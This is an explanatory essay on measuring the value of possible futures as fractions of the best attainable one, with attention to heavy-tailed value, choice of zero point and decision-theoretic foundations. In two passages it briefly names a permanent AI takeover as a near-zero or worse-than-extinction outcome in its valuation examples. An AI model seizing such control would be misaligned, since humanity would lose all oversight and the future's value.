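# Measuring success as a fraction of the best attainable future when value is heavy-tailed

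## What is meant by a fraction of the best possible future?

Some philosophers who write about the long-term future score possible futures as fractions of the best one humanity could reach. Extinction scores 0, the best reachable future scores 1, and every other future is scored relative to those two. The philosopher William MacAskill used such scores in *Better Futures*, an essay series from August 2025, to compare two ways of helping future generations: making humanity more likely to survive, and making the future better if it does.

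The standard example in this literature is common-sense utopia, a society that MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), the second essay of the series. In this society, about a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system, and all of them are very happy. They may do nearly anything that does not harm others, and can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without putting the world at risk. People settle their conflicts by bargaining, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

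A natural answer is that such a society achieves most of the attainable good. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi report that, by their common-sense intuitions, it achieves at least a significant share. On those intuitions, a 0.1% chance of even the best possible future, with painless extinction otherwise, would not be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

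Other ways of valuing the future give a very different answer. On one of them, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reckon that an ideal society that filled the Milky Way, while the other galaxies went to no especially good use, would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia fills a single solar system, so it would achieve an even smaller fraction. Both answers assume the same facts about life in common-sense utopia, but they differ over how value adds up.

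### The definitions

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one that humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If 10,000 equally likely futures were ranked from worst to best, only about one would reach that level.

The best feasible future is the benchmark and has the value 1, though MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell point out in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a companion paper to the series, that a future could in principle score above 1. Extinction has the value 0 and means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. Futures with so much suffering that they are worse than extinction score below 0.

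A mostly-great future has a score of at least 0.5, and a near-best future, or eutopia, has a score of at least 0.9. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth just as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. They use the 0.5 threshold to state their "no easy eutopia" thesis, which gives their essay its title. It holds that very few of the futures humanity might get are mostly-great if humanity survives but nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best ones.

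### Gambles, tails and limits

People can rarely choose a future outright, because each action they take could lead to several outcomes. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. For example, a prospect might combine a 70% chance of a future that scores 0.6 with a 30% chance of extinction, which scores 0. Its expected value is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42.

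A future's score is defined by comparing it with gambles. A score of 0.5 means that having that future for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. High scores are therefore harder to reach than they may seem. Someone who turns down MacAskill and Assadi's gamble, with its 0.1% chance of something better, is only committed to giving common-sense utopia a score above 0.001. To call that society mostly great, they must also judge it at least as good as the coin toss, which has a 50% chance of the best feasible future.

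The distribution of value across possible futures also matters. Adult heights cluster around an average, so adding the tallest person alive to a room of a thousand people barely changes the average height. But if 999 people in a room own $100,000 each and one owns $1 billion, that one person holds about 91% of the room's wealth. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list city sizes, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers as examples, and they suspect that the value people can get from a given amount of resources is heavy-tailed too. If the value of whole futures is distributed like wealth, the benchmark is far more valuable than a typical future, and a future can be good by ordinary standards and still score close to 0.

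Value is bounded if no possible world, however large or splendid, can exceed some fixed amount of it. Value is unbounded if there is no such limit. A toy example shows how much turns on this. Let *n* be the number of equally happy people in a future, in billions, and compare two rules for turning that number into value:

- On the unbounded rule, value is simply *n*. A future with 10 trillion people has a value of 10,000 and a future with 100 billion has a value of 100. If the larger future is the benchmark, the smaller one scores 0.01.
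- On the bounded rule, value is *n*/(*n* + 100), which climbs towards 1 and never gets there. The larger future now has a value of about 0.99 and the smaller one has a value of 0.5, so the smaller one scores about 0.505.

The same society is a near-total failure under the first rule and barely counts as mostly great under the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an illustration with a starker contrast, in which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two bounded views.

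An unbounded rule can still assign a finite value to every actual future. If humanity can only ever reach a finite stock of matter and energy, there is a limit to what it can achieve, and a benchmark can be set below that limit.

### Why people use the measure

The measure is attractive because it puts survival and quality in the same unit. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the futures in which it survives are on average 10% as good as the best feasible future. The numbers are illustrative, but he says they are close to his own views.

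MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as "surviving" if nothing has happened by 2100 to guarantee a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. Failing to survive therefore includes extinction, but also, for example, a permanent takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value. This is close to what other writers call an existential catastrophe, the loss of a large fraction of the value the future could have had.

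The expected value of the future on these numbers is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing the whole risk of a near-zero future would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

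It is easy to see where the 36 comes from. Write S for the chance of survival and F for the average value of the futures in which humanity survives. Removing all risk gains (1 − S) × F, and perfecting the surviving futures gains S × (1 − F). The ratio of the second gain to the first is

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F.

In the example, survival is four times as likely as failure, and surviving futures miss nine times as much value as they achieve, so the ratio is 4 × 9 = 36. Because the two factors multiply, the ratio rises quickly as the estimates become more extreme. The table compares the example with other pairs of estimates from the two papers.

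| Chance of survival (S) | Average value of surviving futures (F) | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from making surviving futures the best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. MacAskill pointed out in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a LessWrong discussion of the series, that if surviving futures achieve 10% of what is possible, the risk of catastrophe only has to be below 90% for this to hold. The size of the ratio depends partly on what counts as equal progress on the two problems. The figure of 36 compares the gains from solving each problem completely, or from solving the same percentage of each. If S or F instead rises by one percentage point, MacAskill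 and Trammell calculate gains of 0.001 and 0.008 respectively, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of 8.

Multiplying two averages also leaves out any correlation between the two quantities. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, surviving futures are worth 19% of the best and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, surviving futures are worth 1% and the risk is 38%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But 95% of preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so a rescued future is worth on average only 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019. That is about a fifth of the 0.10 used in the simple calculation, so work on survival looks even weaker. They grant that in some cases higher risk could go with better futures instead.

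The arithmetic measures how much value is missing but not how hard it would be to get, so it doesn't settle what anyone should work on. MacAskill regards the difficulty of getting that value as the strongest argument against prioritizing better futures, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in priority.

A second attraction of the score is that using it doesn't require a description of the best future. MacAskill thinks that people today have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision would be a great mistake. Someone who agrees can still estimate that humanity is on course for only a small share of the value it could achieve. But such estimates may not deserve much trust, because a person who cannot describe the benchmark will also struggle to say how far away it is.

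A score compares a future with the benchmark and does not show how good the lives in that future are, so low scores are also easy to misread. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns of a "missing mood" in this way of talking. He writes that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value may sound barren or neutral, when it could be wildly better than the world today, with real joy, freedom and discovery.

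### Heavy tails, unlimited value and incomparability

The measure needs a fixed benchmark, and heavy tails can make the benchmark unstable. Suppose the best feasible future turns out to be ten times as good as people had thought, while everything else stays the same. The average score of surviving futures falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the ratio in MacAskill's example rises from 36 to 396, even though nobody's life in those futures has changed. When a few futures are vastly better than the rest, a small change in where the benchmark lies could have a similar effect.

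If value has no upper limit, there may be no best future to divide by. There would be one if humanity can reach only so much, but only if those limits are real and finite. Even then, if the value of the best future is very large, a small chance of reaching it can count for more than a guarantee of something wonderful, such as common-sense utopia.

It may be impossible to give every future a score, because two futures may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, one future might contain many distinct cultures with deep traditions of art and friendship, and another might contain simpler minds in lasting bliss. If these two are incomparable, no single scale can rank them. MacAskill and Moorhouse restrict their formal argument to moral views on which no futures are incomparable, and they call that restriction "a very substantive assumption".

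## When can one future be called half as good as another?

Whether one future can be half as good as another depends on whether the value of a future behaves more like length or more like temperature. A one-metre plank is half as long as a two-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or inches. Ratios of temperatures, however, change with the scale. Highs of 10 °C and 20 °C differ by a factor of 2 in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit they are 50 and 68, which differ by a factor of only 1.36, and nothing about the weather makes one ratio more correct than the other.

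### Scales and their zeros

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. Length has a ratio scale. Its unit is a convention but its zero is not, so every conversion multiplies all lengths by the same constant and preserves their ratios. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit has only an interval scale, because the zero is also a convention. Conversions take the form x′ = ax + b (Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32), and adding b changes the ratios.

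Ratios of differences are safer, because b cancels in a subtraction. A rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Similarly, a period of forty years is twice as long as a period of twenty, but the year 2000 was not twice as late as the year 1000, because dates have an arbitrary zero.

Philosophers often treat well-being as measurable on an interval scale. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, imagines four lives with well-being levels of 10, 6, 5 and 3. The gap between the lives at 10 and 6 is twice the gap between the lives at 5 and 3, but it doesn't follow that the life at 10 is twice as good as the life at 5. Adding 10 to every level moves the zero and puts those two lives at 20 and 15, but the gaps are still 4 and 2.

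### How gambles produce numbers

Nobody has a thermometer for futures, so the numbers have to come from somewhere else. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from a ranking of gambles. They were concerned with what a person prefers. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same method to the question of which prospects are better, from an impartial point of view. The ranking has to satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

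- Completeness: for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Some moral views reject this.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and some third prospect C is at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A.

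Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four conditions exactly when it has a value function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the better prospect always has the higher expected number. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that if v is one such function, the others all have the form av + b, where a is positive. Value therefore has an interval scale, as temperature does in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

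The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's value is then 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Bangkok is worth 75% as much as Cardiff on the first scale and 80% as much on the second, so neither percentage means anything. But on both scales, Bangkok's value is three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

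Continuity and independence both have critics. Continuity implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for the sake of a gain if the chance of it is small enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who think they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. But someone who thinks that some futures are so terrible that no chance of them is worth taking cannot give those futures a finite value.

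The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version with 100 lottery tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the larger prize. No value function fits both choices. Someone who cared about the certainty of a good future in this way could still say which gamble matches common-sense utopia, but multiplying the resulting score by probabilities, as MacAskill does when he compares survival with better futures, would not reliably rank their options.

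### The fraction as a probability

Call the benchmark B, extinction E and the future in question F, and suppose that F lies between the other two. By continuity, there is some chance p such that F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of B and chance 1 − p of E. Equally good prospects have the same expected value, so

v(F) = p × v(B) + (1 − p) × v(E).

Solving for p gives

p = (v(F) − v(E)) / (v(B) − v(E)).

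The fraction p is the difference in value between F and extinction (E), divided by the difference in value between the benchmark (B) and extinction, so it is the same on every scale that represents the ranking. If v(E) = 0 and v(B) = 1, then v(F) = p. A future that is "half as good" as the benchmark is therefore halfway in value between extinction and the benchmark.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) equates the value of humanity's future with the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. She uses this to say what share of that value a catastrophe destroys. Because the amount is a difference, she notes, fractions of it do not presuppose a privileged zero. We still have to choose a baseline, just as a period of time needs a starting date.

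### What happens when the zero moves

Suppose that on some scale extinction has a value of 0, a certain future has a value of 40 and the best has a value of 100. The future's score depends on which outcome is the starting point:

| Outcome that scores 0 | Its value on the original scale | Calculation | Score of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 40/100 | 0.4 |
| A worst future | −100 | 140/200 | 0.7 |
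| A continued present | 20 | 20/80 | 0.25 |

All three scores are correct, but each is based on a different gamble. The score of 0.7 means the future is as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best future and a 30% chance of the worst. Only that score passes the threshold for a mostly-great future.

Comparisons between actions depend less on where the zero is set. In MacAskill's example, the gains from removing all risk and from perfecting the surviving futures were 0.02 and 0.72. If the zero is moved from extinction to a future as far below extinction as the best future is above it, the gains halve to 0.01 and 0.36, but their ratio is still 36. Because gains are differences, moving the zero can change whether a future counts as "mostly great" without changing which action does more good.

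Each starting point has its own difficulties. There may be no worst future, for the same reason that there may be no worst life. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) observes that for any life, however bad, a much worse one seems possible, for example one with much more suffering. It also shows that if the zero is the worst outcome on offer, adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives, and a government can either raise both by 1 unit of well-being or raise Bob alone by 3. The government follows a rule that favours the worse off by adding up twice the square root of each person's level, measured from the zero. With the zero at the lowest level available, helping both scores 4 and helping only Bob scores about 3.5. Adding the option of making both lives worse by 100 units lowers the zero, and the scores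 become 40.2 for helping both and 40.3 for helping only Bob, so the government now helps only Bob.

Ranking prospects by their expected fraction avoids this reversal, because moving the zero point doesn't change the ranking. It can still change whether a label such as "half as good" applies. If the zero point were the worst available outcome, adding an even worse one could raise a future's score from 0.4 to 0.7.

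Setting zero at the value of the present world has the drawback that the zero would change as the world changed. People also disagree about what the present is worth. Forethought suggests, for example, that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries.

### Is extinction a natural zero?

Extinction is a more stable choice for the zero point, provided it means extinction that comes soon. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe. A future with a billion good years before the end therefore does not score 0.

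Even if an empty world has no value, so that extinction scores 0, the scores of other futures still depend on which lives are worth adding to the world. Suppose that two futures have equally many people, with well-being of 10 each in the best future and 5 each in the other, and that each life adds value equal to its well-being minus some neutral level. The second future scores 5/10 if the neutral level is 0, but 1/6 if it is 4. Rabinowicz considers setting the zero of well-being at the level where a life is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing, but warns that there may be a range of such levels. Another candidate is the level of a life with no good or bad experiences, such as one spent in a coma.

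The meaning of extinction also depends on what would happen afterwards. MacAskill (2026), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, the supplement to the essay series, defines value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. Suppose that empty space is worth 0, and that humanity is on course to create 10 units of value out of a possible 100, which gives a score of 0.1. If aliens would otherwise settle the same space and create 5 units, the score falls to 5/95, or about 0.05. A takeover by AI systems that filled the space with worthless structures and kept the aliens out would score about −0.05, which is worse than extinction. Because that score is too far from 0 to count as a near-zero future, humanity would have "survived" the takeover by the letter of MacAskill's definition, though he thinks this goes against the spirit of his argument. When comparing other work with efforts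 to prevent such a takeover, he finds it more natural to set the zero at the takeover itself.

On some moral views, extinction is not bad at all. Greaves gives several reasons why people might think so. Some people judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, and it is unclear what this implies about people who never come to exist. Others give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or think that humanity does more harm than good to other species.

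The formula can break down on these views. If the best feasible future were only as good as extinction, calculating the fraction would mean dividing by zero. If extinction were better than the best feasible future, a higher score would mean a worse future. For example, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at −10, a future at −40 would score 4, while the best would score 1. Greaves faces a similar problem in defining existential catastrophe, and she suggests that people who do not think extinction very bad would need another benchmark. If their reason is the harm that humans do to animals, for instance, they could consider only the intrinsic value of human lives.

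### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures, such as dystopias, may be worse than extinction. No gamble between the best future and extinction can be as bad as such a dystopia, because both outcomes of the gamble are better. The method still works if extinction becomes the middle option. Suppose extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with chance q of the best future and chance 1 − q of the dystopia. Like extinction, the gamble then has an expected value of 0, so the value of the dystopia is −q/(1 − q).

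If an even gamble between the best future and the dystopia is as good as extinction, the dystopia has a value of −1, but if the best future has to be 90% likely for the gamble to be as good as extinction, the dystopia has a value of −9. MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustration for Forethought includes two views on which the worst feasible future has a value of −1 and one on which it has a value of −10,000. On the last view, a 1 in 10,001 chance of the worst future is enough to cancel out the best future in all other cases. A prospect with a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of the worst has a value of 0.98 on the two milder views and about −99 on the severe one.

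Moving the zero down to the worst future would make all of these scores positive but leave the scale nearly useless for telling good futures apart. On the severe view, extinction would score 0.9999 and count as a near-best future.

Negative values also affect the expected value of survival. If the surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average, adding a 1 in 50,000 chance of a future worth −10,000 would lower that average to about −0.1. Preventing extinction would then do harm in expectation. MacAskill explicitly assumes that the average is positive, and his case for the value of survival depends on that assumption.

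### The attitude to risk inside the score

Gambles define the score, so it also reflects how people ought to weigh risks. Suppose that only total welfare, W, matters, and that W is 0 if humanity goes extinct, 10 in one future and 100 in the best future.

Even these totals are controversial. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end. Nebel's *The Sum of Well-Being* looks for a similar operation on well-being, such as joining the parts of a life or considering several lives together, and finds that each proposal has highly controversial implications about what is good.

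Suppose we accept the totals, 10 for the smaller future and 100 for the best. If the value function is v(W) = W, the smaller future scores 10/100 = 0.1. If it is instead v(W) = 1 − exp(−W/10), which rises steeply at first and then levels off, the smaller future has a value of about 0.632 and the best about 0.99995, so the score is about 0.63.

Both functions satisfy the axioms and rank futures in the same order when no risk is involved. But on the linear function the smaller future is as good as a 10% chance of the best future, which has an expected welfare of 10, while on the curved function it is as good as a 63% chance, which has an expected welfare of 63. Someone who accepts the curved function would therefore give up about 53 units of expected welfare to be sure of 10.

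The number 10 in the exponent controls how quickly the curve levels off. If it were 100, the smaller future would score about 0.15, and if it were 5, it would score about 0.86. The people in that future would have the same lives in every case. Whether value should level off is a separate dispute, largely about small chances of enormous value.

The curve could mean that additional welfare is worth less when there is already a lot of it, or that every unit is equally valuable but risk makes a prospect worse. The gambles alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* also argues that the value of a chance of some good can reasonably be more or less than the probability multiplied by the good's value. Its example is a mountain climber who enjoys climbing partly because it is risky. If this is right, a score derived from gambles may combine the value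 of a future with the value of having a chance at something.

### Does "half as good" still mean what it seems to mean?

A future with a tenth of another's welfare is a tenth as good on the linear function but 63% as good on the curved one. Readers might reasonably take "a tenth as good" to mean a tenth as much happiness, so it seems fair to object that a score based on the curved function changes the meaning of "good".

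Economists and philosophers have debated a similar problem. From the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi used von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to defend utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that his result was only about sums of numbers derived from gambles, and that he had given no reason to think those numbers measured well-being. The philosopher Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, treats the link between these numbers and well-being as a fundamental problem. The link would hold if the best prospect were always the one with the greatest expected good. This claim is known as Bernoulli's hypothesis, and Broome thinks it can be justified. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature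 of the theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not think their proposal settles the matter.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, tentatively concludes that "well-being" had no single precise meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi could legitimately choose one. She compares this to calling one cubic package twice as big as another. That could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary talk about size does not favour any of these.

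Her case is stronger because other ways of fixing the scale are hard to find. One proposal is to count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, which assumes that happiness is all that matters and that it comes in steps. Another is to use the physical quantity in the brain that underlies happiness, if there is one. A third is to divide a life into components such as health and education and add up their contributions, but this works only if the value of each component doesn't depend on the others, which is often implausible.

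The same defence works at least partly for the fraction. "Half as good" has no obvious precise meaning when applied to whole futures, so MacAskill and Moorhouse can reasonably give it one. But their definition doesn't justify treating a score as a share of total welfare, which requires the further assumption that value is linear in welfare.

A score can imply more than it seems to, so it is safer to translate it back into a gamble before accepting it. If surviving futures are worth 10% of the best on average, then a 10% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is as good as the whole range of futures that survival makes possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in their Forethought essay that the implications are unintuitive. They write that if few futures are mostly great, people should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction over many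 futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that hoping for such a gamble is different from choosing it, because it may be very wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf. Refusing to take the gamble therefore doesn't show that the score is too low. Someone would also have to think the gamble is a worse prospect, whoever or whatever brings it about.

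## Are the best futures far better than all the rest?

The best futures could be far better than the rest because they use more resources or get more value from the same resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call value per unit of resources "value-efficiency". On a linear view, where attainable value grows in proportion to the resources used well, the two advantages multiply. A civilization that used a tenth of the reachable stars at a tenth of the highest possible efficiency would achieve only 0.01 of the best attainable value.

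### The advantage of size

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it has about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion biological humans around each star, it could support 10²³ people at a time. For simulated people living in computers, he estimated 10³⁸, assuming that the energy of one star can run 10⁴² computing operations per second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ minds per star.

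Common-sense utopia has 10¹¹ people. If lives in all three futures are equally good, it has about 10⁻¹² of the value of the biological supercluster and 10⁻²⁷ of the value of the simulated one. The two superclusters use the same stars, so the simulated one is worth 10¹⁵ times as much only because it uses them more efficiently.

Humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies, which contain roughly 10²² stars, and the Virgo Supercluster is a small part of that total. On a linear view, a civilization would need about ten billion of those galaxies to be mostly great, even if it used every star in them perfectly.

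Bostrom points out that his argument for caring about the size of the future population also works for non-utilitarians who value relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as they don't discount the future or count a person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist. If diversity is good, each additional billion people may add less of it. But size will still matter enormously if some other significant part of the good keeps growing with the population.

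However, size only separates large futures from small ones. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if humanity survives, widespread settlement of other star systems looks feasible and even likely. If most surviving civilizations spread across most of the reachable galaxies, they will have similar resources. The best future would then be far better than the others only if it used those resources far more efficiently.

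### The advantage of efficiency

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers what the most efficient use of resources would be if only pleasure and pain mattered. Computronium is matter turned into the best possible computing hardware. Hedonium is computronium that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium is computronium that produces as much pain as possible. Shulman argues that if a civilization spent a nontrivial share of a galaxy's resources on either, all human and animal life would be negligible in the total. Even computronium built for other tasks would seem to matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium.

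Shulman thinks people's own experience is a poor guide to how intense pleasure could be. In humans, the pleasure of an orgasm may be weaker than the pain of a deadly injury, because we evolved from animals for which dying reduced reproductive success far more than a single sex act increased it. A designed mind would not need to have this asymmetry, so he assumes by default that hedonium and dolorium would be equally intense.

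People who value other things would consider a different material ideal. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources, if there is such a thing. It might be a simple experience of bliss on a tiny computer, or something as large and slow as a planet with a long history.

The Moral Power Laws hypothesis is that, among the states of the world that humans like for their own sake and would want to promote, a few are many orders of magnitude more valuable than most. States that people want more strongly get more weight in this comparison. If future people mainly pursue the less valuable states, they might capture a tiny share of the attainable value. One guess is that the share could be as small as 10⁻²⁰.

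The argument for the hypothesis begins by comparing the minds that the same number of neurons could form. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be enough for about 430 rats, or for nearly 300 million nematode worms. People disagree about which of these would be best, but it would be surprising if all three were about equally valuable. With a thousand times as many neurons, the options would also include a single mind far larger than any human's. Humans are fond of human minds, but it would be a coincidence if evolution had produced the size and design that yields the most value per neuron.

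This argument is stronger for people who think that moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. If value instead comes from what people care about, a strange use of matter that nobody cares about may have no special value. Even then, people could learn that they care about something they had never considered, as some do when they start to think about the welfare of insects. And because people care about different things, a future that one person finds ideal might be almost worthless to another.

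### Possible uses and likely uses

Most ways of arranging matter, unlike minds, works of art or friendships, have no value at all. MacAskill and Assadi argue that it doesn't follow that the best uses of resources will be far better than almost anything future people do. They point out that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, yet nobody concludes that General Motors is unlikely to produce one. Car makers aim to make cars, so the rarity of cars among possible objects is very little evidence about what their factories will produce.

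MacAskill had come close to this mistake five months earlier. The main text of *No Easy Eutopia* is about likely uses of resources. But in a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse support the claim that few uses are even half as efficient as the best by saying that the vast majority of *possible* uses have essentially no value. That is probably true, but it gives little reason to expect future people to choose badly.

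"Likely" also means different things in the two works. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. MacAskill and Assadi expect some future actors to try to maximize the good, and a much smaller number to try to maximize the bad, so they assign some extra probability to the best and worst uses. The Moral Power Laws hypothesis avoids the mistake in another way, because it covers only things that people want.

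### Power laws, heavy tails and large differences

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims. The first is that value follows a power law. In the simplest case, a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the chance that a value exceeds *x* times the minimum is *x* to the power −α. If α is 1, one use in ten is more than 10 times as good as the worst, and one in a thousand is more than 1,000 times as good. If α is 3, only one in a thousand is more than 10 times as good, and only one in a billion is more than 1,000 times as good. So most uses are close in value under a power law with a high tail index.

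The second claim is that value is heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed distributions include power laws and the lognormal, which arises when many independent factors multiply. Extreme values eventually become rarer in a lognormal distribution than in any power law.

The third claim is that the best use of resources is many orders of magnitude better than a typical one. This can be true even if the distribution has no gradual tail. If 99% of resources go to uses worth 1 and the rest to a use worth a million, the best use is a million times better than a typical one, but no uses have values in between. The claim can also be false for a distribution that looks heavy-tailed over most of its range, if physical limits cap value at ten times the typical level.

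A low score needs only the third claim and the assumption that people put most of their resources to typical uses. The name "Moral Power Laws" therefore implies a stronger claim than its argument needs. An exact power law also has no highest value, but there must be some limit to how much value a unit of resources can produce, so the power law could hold only up to that limit.

### The thousandfold test

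MacAskill and Assadi turn the third claim into a precise one, which they call "extremity of the best". They begin with a probability distribution, D, over how efficiently people will use resources if humanity doesn't go extinct soon. From this they make two narrower distributions:

- D* contains the ordinary good uses. It leaves out everything with zero or negative value, and everything at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of D.
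- D° contains only the very best uses, those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.

Extremity of the best is true if the average efficiency in D* is less than a thousandth of the average in D°.

A heavy tail isn't enough to pass this test, because the result also depends on where the distribution is capped. If efficiency follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, and physics caps it at 1,000 times the minimum, the best uses are about 155 times as efficient as the ordinary ones and the claim is false. With the same tail index but a cap of a million times the minimum, the best uses are about 139,000 times as efficient and the claim is true.

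Efficiency can also be negative, because people can use resources to cause suffering. MacAskill and Assadi note that this rules out a simple Pareto or lognormal distribution for D as a whole, since both cover only positive values, so they could at most describe the positive part of D.

### Reports of extreme joy

The evidence about the size of the gap comes mainly from human experience. Both Forethought papers quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up all the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They also quote the novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy and said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his episodes. Ten years is about 315 million seconds, so if he meant this literally and the bliss lasted three seconds, he valued each of those seconds about 100 million times as much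 as an ordinary one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these remarks are probably hyperbole, and doubt that either man would have made the trade.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences with a survey. In 2019 they recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1.75 each. They removed 13 of the 110 responses because these seemed to come from bots or people who weren't answering seriously. The remaining 97 participants, aged 21 to 64, named their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated each from 0 to 10, and then estimated how many times more intense the first experience on each list was than the second.

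After removing unclear or inconsistent answers, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had 77 answers each for pleasure and pain. The median ratio was 2 for both, so at least half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain. The researchers excluded six answers of 100 or more from these figures because the respondents might not have meant them literally.

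A ratio of 2 compares only the top two experiences of a lifetime, so the full range could be much wider. If seven doublings separated the most intense experience from a mild one, it would be 128 times as intense. For a power law with tail index α, the chance that the highest value is more than *r* times the second highest is *r* to the power −α, however many values there are. A median ratio of 2 would correspond to a tail index of 1, and half of all ratios should then fall between about 1.3 and 4, which is close to what people reported.

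But a lognormal distribution could produce similar answers. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy found that their results matched data simulated from a lognormal distribution better than data simulated from a normal one, but they didn't test a power law. They first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests the shape of the results, not the size of the ratios.

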